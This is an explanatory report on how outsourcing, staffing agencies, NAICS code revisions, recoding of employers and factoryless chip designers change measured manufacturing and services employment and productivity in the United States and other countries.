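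In the earlier two-industry example, with jobs in place of hours, producing manufactured goods initially takes 54 jobs at manufacturers and 6 at service firms. After manufacturers outsource more services, it takes 45 jobs at manufacturers and 15 at service firms. The regrouped total is 60 both times, so outsourcing does not affect it. In the seven countries this total fell substantially, so the fall must have some other cause.

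| Manufacturing's share of all hours worked | Early 1980s | Mid-1980s | Early 1990s | Mid-1990s | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By industry code | 22.6% | 21.6% | 20.1% | 18.0% | −4.6 |
| Regrouped by final product | 29.0% | 28.0% | 25.6% | 22.2% | −6.8 |

Business services, which in this study include trade, transport and finance, supplied 19.9% of the hours behind manufactured goods in the early 1980s and 25.9% by the mid-1990s. Yet manufacturing's share fell further after regrouping than it did by industry code, because manufacturers were also sending more of their output to service producers. The share of manufacturers' hours that went into services rose from 11.7% to 15.1%. These hours count as manufacturing by industry code but as services after regrouping.

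The study can't separate productivity growth from weak demand, because both reduce the hours needed for manufactured goods. It also covers only labour within the seven countries, so it misses the hours worked on parts that firms buy from elsewhere. Montresor and Vittucci Marzetti doubt that trade explains much, since the seven countries' combined exports and imports of manufactured goods nearly balanced. But surpluses in Germany and Japan offset a deficit in the United States, so the pooled result is weaker evidence about the United States alone. The data also end before China's large gains in world manufacturing.

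### Factory workers on someone else's payroll

When a factory job moves to a staffing agency, official statistics stop counting it in manufacturing, even if the work stays on the same assembly line. The agency is the worker's legal employer, so the statistics put the job in the temporary help industry, part of the administrative and support sector. Statistical agencies do not systematically collect the number of such workers in factories.

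*Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Temporary Help Services* (Dey, Houseman and Polivka, 2017) estimates how many temporary agency workers were assigned to manufacturers. It multiplies the number of agency workers in each of 18 occupational groups, taken from an employer survey, by the share of that group assigned to manufacturing. The shares come from five household surveys between 1995 and 2005, in which agency workers reported the industry they were assigned to. About 85% of those in production jobs named manufacturing.

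| Year | Agency workers in US manufacturing | As a share of manufacturers' own employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 871,000 | 6.1% |
| 2007 | 969,000 | 7.0% |
| 2009 | 672,000 | 5.8% |
| 2015 | 1,194,000 | 9.7% |

These figures imply that manufacturers' own payrolls shrank by roughly two million between 2003 and 2015, while the number of agency workers rose by 323,000. Staffing agencies therefore account for about a sixth of the apparent job loss. However, the household surveys stopped in 2005, and the later figures assume that the pattern of agency assignments stayed the same. The level is also uncertain. *Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Staffing Services* (Dey, Houseman and Polivka, 2012) puts the addition to manufacturing employment at 9.2% in 2006, while the 2017 update puts it at 7.2% for that year. The earlier paper's figure for 1989 was 2.3%, so the addition clearly grew.

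Manufacturers usually let agency workers go first, and in the recession of 2007 to 2009 their number in factories fell by almost 300,000 in two years. Industry tables recorded those losses under administrative and support services, even though the work was in factories.

Agency staff also distort productivity. The official measure divides manufacturers' shipments, adjusted for inflation, by the hours of their own employees. If a manufacturer replaces its own assembly workers with agency workers, shipments stay the same and recorded hours fall, so productivity appears to rise. Dey and colleagues recalculated growth with the agency hours included:

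| Period | Published growth per year | With agency workers' hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2009 | −2.00% | −1.54% |
| 2009–2012 | 5.00% | 4.24% |
| 2007–2015 | 1.42% | 1.13% |

The published figures exaggerated both the slump and the recovery. Over the whole period they overstated annual growth by about 0.3 points, or 0.2 points under a more cautious assumption about where agency workers went. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes a measure of multifactor productivity that counts purchased services as an input. This should remove the problem, but *Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Employment Services* (2006), an earlier paper by the same three economists, found that the measure did not capture the whole effect of staffing services.

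### Services inside manufacturing firms

Jobs can also move from manufacturing to services within one company, without outsourcing. In *Structural Change Within versus Across Firms*, Ding, Fort and colleagues (2022) used confidential census records to track nearly every private non-farm workplace in the United States from 1977 to 2019, grouping workplaces by owner. They used industry codes that Fort and a co-author had made consistent across the 1997 switch to a new code system.

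Employment in manufacturing plants fell from 17.7 million to 12.1 million, while employment everywhere else rose by 71.7 million. Firms that had owned a manufacturing plant at some point accounted for 11.3 million of that rise, or 16%. A looser definition, which follows workplaces through mergers and takeovers, raises the figure to 22.8 million, or 32%. Most of the growth at manufacturing firms came from those that survived the whole period, which made up less than 1% of all firms in 2019.

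Within professional and technical services, these firms grew mainly in computer systems design, research and development, and architecture and engineering. Among firms that survived to 2016 and had computer systems design sites by then, the average share of employees in manufacturing fell from 40% in 1977 to 15% in 2016. Some were doing more design and research for their own products, and others had begun to sell services to customers. Census rules prevent the economists from naming firms, but public company records show that IBM and Unisys made the change.

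This seems to contradict Berlingieri's finding that the growth of business services happened mostly across firm boundaries. An earlier draft of the same work, *Structural Change Within Versus Across Firms* (Ding, Fort and colleagues, 2019), presented the two findings as a contrast and attributed 32% of the whole shift from manufacturing to services to surviving firms that cut manufacturing jobs while adding service jobs. But both findings can be right, because the studies used different measures. Berlingieri looked at auxiliary units' share of all jobs, while Ding and colleagues counted every workplace outside manufacturing that a manufacturing firm owned, including its shops and warehouses.

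The 16% to 32% does not measure how much factory work was relabeled as services. A supermarket chain that once owned a single commercial bakery would count as a manufacturing firm, and all its new shops would count toward the growth. A firm that closes a plant and opens a laboratory also doesn't usually move the same people from one to the other, so the NAICS codes are correct to record the plant's jobs as lost and the laboratory's as new.

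Ding and colleagues also tested what pushes firms towards services, using the growth of Chinese imports between 1997 and 2007. Chinese competition in a firm's own products cut its manufacturing jobs. Cheaper Chinese inputs raised employment outside manufacturing, but only at firms that already had auxiliary units such as research laboratories. For a firm of 500 people with such units, a 10-point rise in China's share of the European market for its inputs raised that employment by 19%. The study used European market shares as a proxy for China's own growth, to separate it from changes in America. So some of the growth in service jobs was a response to trade and did not involve firms buying services.

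### How much of the decline was real

The estimates of outsourcing's contribution measure different things, so the last column below gives only a rough idea of its size, and different figures don't necessarily conflict.

| Study | Place and period | What it counts as moved | Share of manufacturing's decline left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlingieri | US, 1947–2002 | All changes in input-output links | 75% |
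| Berlingieri | US, 1947–2002 | Business services only | 84% |
| Calver and Capeluck | Canada, from 1976 or later | Business service work | At least 92% |
| Dey and colleagues | US, 2003–2015 | Agency workers in factories | About 84% of jobs lost |
| Montresor and Vittucci Marzetti | Seven countries, early 1980s to mid-1990s | All services that go into goods | More than 100% |

The American results can't be added together, because staffing agencies belong to professional and business services and some of the same workers are in both estimates. Berlingieri notes that firms outsourced other services too, which would push the figure for business services up, while new services and rising prices push it down. In the United States, outsourcing seems to explain about a sixth of manufacturing's lost share of employment, and probably no more than a quarter. That would make at least three-quarters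 of the decline real, in the sense that the work did not simply continue in another sector. In Canada, the real share of the decline was probably above nine-tenths.

A real decline in manufacturing employment does not mean that the country made less. Capeluck attributes most of Canada's decline before 2000 to faster productivity growth in manufacturing than in other sectors, and most of the decline afterwards to weak output growth.

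These are averages over decades, and outsourcing can matter much more over a few years. Between the early and mid-1980s, hours worked in manufacturing in the seven countries fell by 1.4%, but the total hours needed to produce manufactured goods, including those worked at service suppliers, did not fall. The apparent loss of manufacturing labour was work that had moved to other industries. By the mid-1990s, this total was 12% below its level in the early 1980s, a decline that the movement of work between industries does not explain.

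## What happens to the figures when only the codes change?

The figures can change when a firm hires a contractor or opens a laboratory, but they can also change when no firm does anything different. A government can revise its list of industries, or a statistical agency can give employers new codes, often to correct old mistakes. Two agencies can also code the same workplace differently, so the answer depends on whose figures a reader uses.

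### The American switch of 1997

The United States replaced its old Standard Industrial Classification with NAICS in 1997, but agencies took years to convert their data. The Census Bureau's main research database, which covers every private non-farm workplace since 1976, did not switch until 2002. Fort and Klimek (2016), in *The Effects of Industry Classification Changes on US Employment Composition*, measured how much of the apparent change in the economy came from the switch. Ding and colleagues used Fort and Klimek's consistent codes to follow manufacturing firms into services.

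The 1997 economic census gave each establishment both an old code and a new one, so comparing the two shows which jobs changed sector only because the codes changed. About 1.4 million manufacturing jobs, or 7.6% of the total, moved to services. So did about 8.7 million retail jobs, almost 40% of the sector, largely because the old system had counted restaurants as retailers. Another 1.8 million wholesale jobs were reclassified, most often to retail.

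Some of these jobs moved because NAICS defined sectors differently. Newspaper and magazine publishers, for example, moved from manufacturing to services. Others moved because the old system had coded auxiliary units by the industry they served. In 1997 about 11,000 of these units, with 1.2 million workers, had manufacturing codes.

The double coding covers only one year. To get a consistent history, Fort and Klimek had to give a 2002 NAICS code to every workplace in every year from 1976 to 2009, including workplaces that had closed long before NAICS existed. Their method has five steps:

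1. Start with the latest years, which already have NAICS codes, and work backwards.
2. If a workplace's code is missing or incomplete in one year, copy it from a year in which the same workplace had a full code.
3. If an old code corresponds to only one new code, use the new code.
4. If an old code splits into several new ones, check which code the workplace received after 2001, and use it if it is one of the candidates.
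5. If that fails, draw one of the candidates at random, using the shares found among workplaces of similar size. If 60% of them went to one new industry, the workplace has a 60% chance of going there too.

The random draws are the method's weak point because they may assign the wrong code to any one workplace, though they should give roughly the right totals. The method depends on them most for workplaces that closed before 2002. Fort and Klimek advise researchers not to use the codes of workplaces for which no source recorded an industry.

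The effect is easiest to see between 2001 and 2002, when the database changed systems:

| Sector | Change in jobs, using each year's own codes | Change in jobs, using consistent codes |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −18.8% | −7.9% |
| Wholesale trade | −17% | +5% |
| Retail trade | −35.7% | −2.8% |
| Services | +30.8% | −1.2% |

The new codes accounted for more than half of the apparent fall in manufacturing. They also made services appear to grow by almost a third in a year when services actually shrank.

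China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, so an economist using the unadjusted records could have mistaken the effect of the new codes for a collapse in manufacturing caused by Chinese competition. Statistical agencies adjusted their published series to avoid this, but the adjusted figures still differ from other estimates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics shows manufacturing employment falling by 18% between March 2001 and March 2007, while Fort and Klimek's codes, applied to Census Bureau data, give 15.4%, a difference of more than 400,000 jobs. Some of that difference may come from the two agencies' different lists of employers rather than from the codes. Agencies will soon convert their data again, to the 2027 version of NAICS, while firms are adopting AI, and researchers could mistake the effect of the new codes for the effect of AI.

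### Online shops in the 2022 revision

Later revisions of NAICS have been smaller, but the one in 2022 reorganised retail trade. The previous version had 12 retail subsectors. Eleven grouped shops by what they sold, and the twelfth, nonstore retailers, covered businesses that sold online, by post, through vending machines or at the customer's door. This distinction made less sense as ordinary shops began to take orders online. A chain that sold the same clothes in shops and on its website counted as a clothing store, while a rival with only a website was a nonstore retailer. The committee that maintains NAICS concluded, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2021), that the internet had become "a generic method of delivery for goods and services". The 2022 version removed the nonstore subsector and merged four others into two, which left nine.

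Haley and Keller (2023), in *The NAICS 2022 update and its effect on BLS employment estimates*, describe what the Bureau of Labor Statistics did with the jobs in its monthly payroll survey. It moved 68,000 jobs at online and mail-order sellers, about 15% of the total, out of retail altogether. They went to corporate managing offices, which belong to professional and business services. The bureau divided the other 85% by product:

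| New retail subsector | Share of the online and mail-order jobs that stayed in retail |
|---|---|
| Sporting goods, hobby, books and miscellaneous | 46% |
| General merchandise | 16% |
| Clothing, shoes and jewellery | 13% |
| Health and personal care | 12% |
| Furniture, electronics and appliances | 9% |
| Others | 4% |

The 68,000 jobs are less than half a percent of a sector that employs about 15 million people, so the retail total hardly changed, but every subsector changed. Someone who compared clothing shops in an old release with clothing retailers in a new one would see extra jobs that came only from the new codes. The revision also removed the category that showed most directly whether online sellers were displacing shops. A code reserved for companies that sell AI services could also be removed if most software companies started selling them.

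Most of the jobs affected by the revision were easy to convert. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *QCEW Introduces NAICS 2022 Industry Coding* sorts the changes by type, using employment in 2019:

| What happened to the old code | Old codes | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Renumbered | 14 | 2.4 million |
| Moved whole into a broader new industry | 47 | 8.1 million |
| Merged with others into a new industry | 73 | 4.1 million |
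| Split between industries | 7 | 1.1 million |

In the first three cases, anyone can rebuild the history by adding old series together. Only the splits require someone to find out what each workplace does. O'Kray-Murphy, an economist at the University of Arizona, puts the number of jobs affected at about 17 million, compared with 5.3 million in the 2017 revision and 12 million in 2012. Counts like these overstate a revision's disruption, because most of the jobs only get a new label.

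To convert the payroll survey to the new codes, the bureau calculated what share of each old industry's jobs belonged in each new one. A fixed share is accurate for the period it comes from, but applying it to earlier years can distort growth. Suppose online sellers had 1,000 employees ten years ago, 700 of whom sold books, toys and sports goods. Today they have 2,000 employees, of whom 920, or 46%, sell those things. That group grew by 31%. Applying today's 46% to both years would put the earlier figure at 460 instead of 700, and the group would appear to have doubled. Following individual workplaces through time, as Fort and Klimek did, avoids this problem where the records are good enough.

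A revision that changes only the codes cannot change total employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Details on the conversion to the 2022 North American Industry Classification System* confirms that total non-farm employment did not change in any state or metropolitan area.

### Who owns the warehouse?

Critics still complain about how the 1997 switch to NAICS treated auxiliary units. In *Measuring industry employment, 1990–2018* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2021), Robertson gives the example of a retailer that runs its own warehouse. Under the old rule, the warehouse counted as retail. If the retailer turned it into a separate company and bought storage from it, retail would lose jobs and warehousing would gain them, even though the same people were doing the same work. Under NAICS, the warehouse counts as warehousing whoever owns it, so the split doesn't change either industry's job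 count.

NAICS misses a different kind of change when the retailer moves its business online. In the table, the retailer starts with 500 shop staff and 100 warehouse staff. In the last row, it still owns the warehouse but has cut 100 shop jobs and added 100 warehouse jobs to send out online orders.

| | Old rule: retail | Old rule: warehousing | NAICS: retail | NAICS: warehousing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
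| At the start | 600 | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Warehouse becomes a separate company | 500 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Retailer moves sales online instead | 600 | 0 | 400 | 200 |

The old rule records a change when only the owner is different, but not when a fifth of the shop jobs have gone. NAICS describes the work correctly in both cases. But its figures would show retail shrinking and warehousing growing, without showing that one company was behind both. The same would be true if a bank adopting AI cut jobs in its branches and hired people at a separate data centre.

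Robertson then tested how much the choice of rule matters. The bureau no longer records which sites are auxiliary, so the study approximates the old rule. For each quarter from 1990 to 2018, it groups the sites that share a federal employer identification number, which employers use for tax, and assigns them all to the sector where the group has the most staff. A large company can hold several of these numbers, so a group is sometimes smaller than the whole enterprise.

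The table compares the results with the official figures, which are based on a separate code for each site. The middle column shows how far the firm-coded level ended above or below the official one, with both set to 100 in early 1990.

| Sector | Difference in level at the end of 2018 | Difference in jobs gained or lost, 1990–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | +8.6% | +317,000 |
| Professional and business services | +5.3% | −6,000 |
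| Retail trade | +3.0% | +522,000 |
| Construction | +0.7% | +37,000 |
| Manufacturing | −1.8% | −685,000 |
| Transportation and warehousing | −3.0% | −278,000 |
| Information | −7.5% | −219,000 |

Robertson concluded that the official figures and figures coded by firm usually show similar trends, with some moderate deviations. This is the best evidence against treating every industry figure as suspect. Even in wholesale trade, where the gap is widest, it is about 0.3% a year. But the direction of change differs in the information sector, which includes publishing and telecommunications. The official figures show the sector about 2% larger at the end of 2018 than in early 1990, while coding by firm shows it about 5% smaller.

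The figure of 685,000 for manufacturing overstates the difference in trend, because most of it comes from a larger starting point. Coding by firm counts manufacturers' head offices and warehouses as manufacturing, so the sector starts out larger and the same percentage fall removes more jobs. The difference in trend, 1.8%, amounts to only about 230,000 jobs at manufacturing's 2018 size.

Manufacturing does worse when its firms' other sites are included, even though Ding and colleagues found that manufacturing firms added millions of jobs outside their factories. The results differ because Ding and colleagues kept counting a firm as a manufacturer if it had ever owned a plant, while Robertson's method reassigns firms every quarter. Under Robertson's method, when a manufacturer's service staff come to outnumber its factory staff, the whole firm moves out of manufacturing, including its remaining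 factory workers.

Retail jobs grew by about 3.3 million when coded by site and 3.8 million when coded by firm. The gap is partly due to retailers building up their own warehouses. Warehouses' share of retail firms' employment rose by 1.6 percentage points to 2.3%, and head offices' share rose by 1.1 points to 1.9%. Both changes are consistent with the growth of online selling.

Employment figures coded by firm can broadly match the official figures over 28 years and still differ from them over one or two. In Robertson's quarterly data, wholesale employment coded by firm rose 2.8% between the third quarter of 2002 and the first quarter of 2003, while the official figure fell 0.6%. Information employment coded by firm dropped 4.3% in the third quarter of 1994 and more than recovered in the next quarter, while the official figure rose slightly in both. Jumps like these probably occur because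 large employers move from one sector to another as their mix of staff changes. AI has spread through workplaces so recently that studies of its effects rely on periods short enough for such jumps to matter.

### New codes for old employers

An employer's code can also change when the classification does not. In the best documented American case, from the first quarter of 2013, the Bureau of Labor Statistics recoded employers who provide non-medical help at home to elderly and disabled people. It decided that they had been wrongly coded as private households, the industry for people who employ domestic staff, and moved them to services for the elderly and persons with disabilities, in the health care and social assistance sector. Fett and Pinkleton, in *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2014 Benchmarks*, put the number of jobs moved at about 466,000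 and call the change "noneconomic".

This correction posed a bigger problem than an ordinary move between industries, because the monthly payroll survey does not cover private households. The 466,000 jobs, more than the American economy added in any single month of 2014, would have entered the headline total as if employers had just created them. To prevent this, the Bureau of Labor Statistics used its detailed records, with help from the states concerned, to rebuild the survey's earlier figures as though the jobs had always been classified correctly. The bureau lists California, Massachusetts, Missouri, Nebraska, Texas and Washington as the states most affected.

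The quarterly census of jobs, which comes from the same tax records, kept the break. The consultancy Chmura found in *Recent Industry Reclassifications Have Major Impact on Analysis* that employment growth in private households fell from 15.9% in the last quarter of 2012 to −61.7% in the first quarter of 2013. One set of the bureau's figures therefore showed a steep drop in domestic work while another showed no such drop, and neither reflected anything that had happened to the workers.

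Breaks of this kind tend to occur at the same time each year. The Pennsylvania Department of Labor & Industry says in *QCEW-Related Products* that new codes enter the quarterly census between the fourth quarter and the first, and that they can make employment and wages rise or fall sharply. A sudden change at that point, with no matching change in the total number of workers, is more likely to come from recoding than from automation.

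Agencies have to keep individual employers' data confidential, so the documented cases involve groups of employers and rarely let a reader identify one. Yet a single large employer can dominate a narrow industry in a small state. Codes can also be out of date for some time before anyone changes them. *The Business Establishment List* (Parker, Spletzer and Searson, 2000) describes a three-year cycle on which state agencies checked whether each code was still right.

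A recoding is hardest to interpret when the new code is correct. Suppose a translation agency with 100 staff at one site starts selling its own AI translation software. It lays off 20 translators, and two years later the software brings in most of its revenue. At the next review, the state moves the site from translation services to software publishing. In the figures, translation has now lost 100 jobs and software has gained 80, though only 20 people were laid off and translators hold many of the 80 software jobs. The bureau rebuilt the home-care figures because the old code had been a mistake. The translation agency's code changed because its business did, so there is no mistake to correct and the break stays in the data.

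### Two lists of the same workplaces

In November 2012, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau, which keep separate lists of American employers, began exchanging some data on companies with several sites. *Improving the Business Register through Data‐Sharing* (Yarbrough, 2014) reports what the Census Bureau learned from the exchange.

In March 2014, staff from both agencies reviewed 40 workplaces whose NAICS codes differed between the two lists. Several of the mismatches came from combined reports, which the Census Bureau lets companies file for many sites at once in industries where reporting output site by site is hard, such as mining and mobile telephony. Once a site is in a combined report, its code rarely changes unless the company writes in a new description of what the site does. Companies have little reason to do so, because taking a site out of the report means filling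 in more forms. A call centre that had become a software office could therefore keep its old Census Bureau code for years while a state agency gave it a new one. Forty cases chosen for review cannot show how common this is.

The agencies also define a company with several sites differently. The Census Bureau groups sites by federal employer number, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics groups those that share an unemployment insurance account, which covers only one state. A chain with one shop in each of ten states could be one company with ten sites on the Census Bureau's list and ten single-site employers on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' list. When Yarbrough compared the lists, more than 200,000 (63%) of the Census Bureau's employer numbers for companies with several sites were missing from the other agency's file of such companies. Four states had refused to share their records, but that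 explained only about a tenth of the missing numbers.

Some workers appear twice on the Census Bureau's list of employers. Many small firms use a professional employer organisation, which becomes a joint employer of their staff and handles the payroll. Tax records then show the staff at the organisation, which is classified under administrative and support services, and the firm seems to have no employees. Using the shared data, the Census Bureau added nearly 2,600 of these client firms, with almost 130,000 employees, to its list. This improved its measure of the clients' output, which came to more than $40 billion in sales. But the bureau could not easily remove the same workers from the professional employer organisations, so both industries' totals included them.

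Cao, Hyatt and colleagues (2026) have since linked the two lists in more detail in *New U.S. Business Establishments*. In 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counted about 9.2 million private workplaces and the Census Bureau about 7.5 million, though the two counts had agreed in the early 2000s. Slightly more than half of the divergence between 2004 and 2016 came from employers that appeared on only one list. These were largely the home care providers that the BLS had recoded in 2013, many of which the Census Bureau's list does not cover. Most of the rest came from firms with more sites on the BLS list. In 2016, 167,000 firms had one site each on the Census Bureau's list but 621,000 sites in total on the BLS list. About a third of these firms were in professional and business services.

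The two agencies' job totals are much closer, differing by at most about 5%, so they mainly disagree about how to divide firms into sites. That still affects industry figures. A consultancy counted as one site gets one code for all its staff, but if it is counted as four, its programmers, trainers and back-office staff can fall into different industries. Parker and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1994 data. For companies with several sites, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' list showed more industries per company than the Census Bureau's, even though it showed fewer sites.

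These differences carry over into GDP by industry. Parker and colleagues explain that BEA uses labour cost figures based on one list and output figures based on the other. Suppose a software studio pays its staff $30 million and produces $50 million of output. If one agency codes it as a software publisher and the other as a computer systems designer, its output is counted in publishing and its pay in systems design. Publishing then appears to need less labour than it does, the same pattern an economist might expect if AI were replacing programmers. BEA adjusts the data to reconcile the two, but in 2000 it considered the adjustments too difficult for its industry accounts to fit together completely.

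Even when both agencies agree on what a workplace does, they can use different versions of the code list, because the Census Bureau won't finish most of its move to the 2022 codes until the end of 2027. It published its first results on those codes in January 2024. Two surveys that run every five years will follow later, one on vehicles in 2028 and one on freight in 2030. The bureau will restate earlier figures on the new codes where it can.

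Until agencies finish switching to the 2022 codes, some simple calculations are impossible. The Census Bureau reissued its *2022 Annual Retail Trade Survey* using the 2017 codes, which include nonstore retailers as an industry. The current payroll series uses the 2022 codes, which have no such industry. An economist who wants to know whether online retailers are selling more per worker, perhaps because AI now answers their customers, can find the sales in the survey but not the matching jobs in the payroll series.

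## Which industry does a firm belong to if others make its goods?

A company that designs and sells chips but pays another company to make them does not fit neatly into any industry. It sells goods under its own name, as a manufacturer does, but its employees don't make them. It also resells finished goods at a higher price, as a wholesaler does, but many of its employees may be research engineers. Statisticians call such a firm a factoryless goods producer. The chip industry calls it "fabless" because it owns no fabrication plant, and calls the company that makes the chips a foundry. The leading AI chips come from fabless firms, above all Nvidia, which pays contractors such as Taiwan's TSMC to make them.

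The arrangement is older than the chip industry. American clothing companies moved production to Japan in the 1950s, and toy companies did something similar in the 1970s, according to Bayard, Byrne and Smith in *The Scope of U.S. "Factoryless Manufacturing"*. Factoryless firms' share of world chip sales rose from 3% in 1993 to 25% in 2012. By then, 46% of the manufacturers in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, paid contractors to make some or all of their products.

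### One chip designer, three codes

A hypothetical chip designer has 1,000 staff at a single site. It sells $1,000 million of chips a year, pays a foreign foundry $400 million to make them and spends $100 million on other inputs, so its value added is $500 million. The table shows how each of three hypothetical sectors would change if the designer were classified there.

| Sector that takes in the designer | Designer's measured output | Sector's jobs, before and after | Sector's value added per worker, before and after |
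|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | $1,000 million | 4,000 → 5,000 | $150,000 → $220,000 |
| Wholesale trade | $600 million | 5,000 → 6,000 | $100,000 → $167,000 |
| Research services | $1,000 million | 2,000 → 3,000 | $120,000 → $247,000 |

A wholesaler's output is its margin, the difference between what it pays for goods and what it sells them for. Moving the designer to wholesale trade therefore cuts its output by $400 million but leaves its value added at $500 million. The research row assumes that statisticians still treat the chips as the designer's own product. Whichever sector the designer joins appears to become far more productive, though no one in the country is working differently.

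The code matters most when a firm gives up its factory. Suppose the designer used to employ another 3,000 people making chips on the same site. If it closes the factory and the site's code changes to wholesale trade, recorded manufacturing employment falls by 4,000, although only 3,000 people lost their jobs. The pump company's surviving jobs also left manufacturing when its main activity changed.

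American agencies have not agreed on an industry code for factoryless producers. Bayard and colleagues report that the Census Bureau generally puts them in wholesale trade. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' payroll survey puts some of them in the management of companies, while its producer price programme uses some of their prices in manufacturing price indexes. The Economic Classification Policy Committee, the group of statistical agencies that maintains NAICS, warned that such inconsistencies could make productivity figures misleading. In the example, if agencies count the designer's value added in manufacturing and its jobs in wholesale trade, value added per worker is $275,000 in manufacturing and $83,000 in wholesale trade.

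The designer's classification also affects trade figures. Suppose the foundry ships every chip straight to customers outside the designer's country. *Globalisation* (2023), an options paper from Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), compares two ways to record this. If the designer is classed as a trader, the accounts show net exports of $600 million, with the $400 million paid to the foundry recorded as a "negative export". If it is classed as a manufacturer, they show $1,000 million of exports and $400 million of imports. The trade balance is the same either way, and the ONS preferred the second method.

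Both methods need data on goods that never cross the country's border, and American customs forms do not collect that data. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) concludes that US accounts therefore miss most of what Nvidia earns on chips it sells abroad, even when those chips later enter the United States inside servers.

### Where American chip designers are counted

To find out which industry codes chip designers have, Bayard and colleagues looked up company names from two industry directories in the Census Bureau's confidential records. They found about 525 firms in the 2007 economic census. About 470 of these had a single site, not counting any separate management office.

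| Sector, 2007 | Single-site chip designers | Jobs at all the matched firms | Sales of all the matched firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 120 | 29,000 | $19 billion |
| Services | 245 | 12,000 | $2 billion |
| Manufacturing | 100 | 14,000 | $5 billion |

The Census Bureau's practice was to treat factoryless producers as wholesalers, but more than half of the single-site firms were in services, mostly programming, systems design, research and engineering. This can be correct under the primary activity rule, since a small designer may spend most of its money on research. Wholesale trade still had about half the jobs and most of the sales. Some of the jobs were in manufacturing, which means that some firms on the list also ran their own plants.

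Designers look different from ordinary wholesalers. In 2002, typical annual earnings at their wholesale sites were about $81,000, twice those at other sites in the same industries. Three metropolitan areas accounted for about two-thirds of the designers' wholesale revenue, compared with about a quarter for the other sites. Bayard and colleagues suggest that designers cluster to share specialised workers, while ordinary wholesalers locate near customers and transport.

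### How much would move into manufacturing

The same economists estimated how much larger manufacturing would be if it included all factoryless producers. The 2002 and 2007 censuses asked wholesale sites whether they designed products and whether they bought contract manufacturing. Counting only sites that answered yes to both would have added $96 billion, or 4%, to manufacturing value added in 2007, while counting sites that answered yes to either would have added $303 billion, or 13%. Only about half the sites answered, and after estimating the missing answers the economists put the increase at 5% to 20%. In the semiconductor industry, adding the designers' wholesale sites would have raised shipments from $75 billion to $92 billion.

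GDP would not change, because other sectors would lose the same amount of value added, but the measured history of some industries would. Value added in American computer manufacturing fell from $9 billion in 2010 to $3 billion in 2011, while Apple's worldwide iPad sales rose from $5 billion to $20 billion. Bayard and colleagues assumed, as an admittedly fanciful illustration, that Apple's margin was 40% and that half of it was value added at American sites. On those assumptions, counting the iPad in computer manufacturing would have added $1 billion to the industry in 2010 and $4 billion in 2011 (they give a larger figure, $6 billion), and the industry would have shrunk by 30% instead of two-thirds.

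The main estimate for jobs comes from *Factoryless Goods Producers in the US* (Bernard and Fort, 2013), which uses the same two censuses. It counts a wholesale site as factoryless if the site designed products and either made them or paid another company to do so. The lower figure includes only sites that answered the questions, while the upper figure assumes that the rest resembled those that did.

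| Year | Jobs that would move, lower figure | Jobs that would move, upper figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 595,000 | 1,311,000 |
| 2007 | 431,000 | 1,934,000 |

The upper figure for 2007 is probably a mistake. Bernard and Fort's inputs for that year are 45,624 sites with an average of 23.6 workers, which gives about 1.08 million jobs, or 8% of manufacturing employment rather than the 14% in the paper. The drop in the lower figure doesn't show that factoryless production declined, because the 2007 census used different questions and included them for only 49 of the 71 wholesale industries.

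Their definition is also looser than the official one. Of the 28,331 sites that met it in 2002, 18,539 did some manufacturing, so they were not strictly factoryless. If jobs were spread evenly across the sites, the other 9,792 would have had about 200,000 workers. But the estimate leaves out factoryless producers in services, where Bayard and colleagues found many of the chip designers. The number of jobs that would move is therefore uncertain by a factor of several.

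### The American dispute

In January 2009 the Office of Management and Budget asked the public how to classify firms that have others make their goods. Of the ten responses on this question, four favoured manufacturing and four favoured another classification, such as wholesale trade or a new sector. One reported that sign makers had the same problem, and the last said there was too little information to choose.

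In 2010 the committee favoured classifying these firms as manufacturers, because a manufacturer can buy in parts, labour or marketing without changing industry. A company that assembles generators from purchased castings and windings is a generator manufacturer, and the committee saw no reason for this to change if the company also contracted out the final assembly. Construction already followed the same rule, since a developer who puts up buildings through subcontractors counts as a builder. The committee also objected to classifying these firms in wholesale trade, because a chip designer earns its margin from its designs and the risks it takes, not from distributing goods as a wholesaler does.

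The objection to classifying factoryless producers as manufacturers was that manufacturing means physically making things. The committee conceded that its choice could exaggerate the importance of manufacturing, and wrote that there was "no 'correct' argument or solution". It encouraged agencies to label factoryless producers, contract manufacturers and ordinary manufacturers separately within each industry. Readers could then have left out the firms without factories, which would have answered much of the objection, but agencies would first have had to identify those firms.

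The Office of Management and Budget adopted the recommendation in 2011, to take effect by 2017. To identify the firms, the Census Bureau added a question to two of its 2012 surveys. The economic census asked individual sites whether they had bought contract manufacturing services from other companies or from their own company's foreign plants. Packaging, assembly and goods bought for resale didn't count. The Company Organization Survey asked the whole company a similar question, but only about manufacturing that used the company's patents, trade secrets or proprietary technology.

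Meanwhile, opposition grew among companies that did their own manufacturing. The Precision Machined Products Association, which represents machined-parts makers, campaigned against the change. *Factoryless Goods Producer Classification Proposal Withdrawn*, an article in the trade magazine Production Machining, called factoryless firms "phantom" manufacturers. Epoch AI describes another objection, that counting goods made overseas as American exports would undermine efforts to promote U.S. manufacturing. In August 2014 the Office of Management and Budget dropped the 2017 deadline, saying agencies needed more time for research and testing.

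The survey results then weakened the proposal further. According to Kamal (2023), *A Portrait of US Factoryless Goods Producers*, between 48% and 61% of sites answered the economic census question, depending on the sector. When the Census Bureau interviewed some of them, it found that they had understood the question differently. For example, a company that orders jackets made to its own design could reasonably say either that it buys a manufacturing service or that it buys jackets for resale. In 2015 the Office of Management and Budget concluded that the question had failed to provide "accurate and reliable identification" of factoryless producers, and asked agencies to keep looking for a method.

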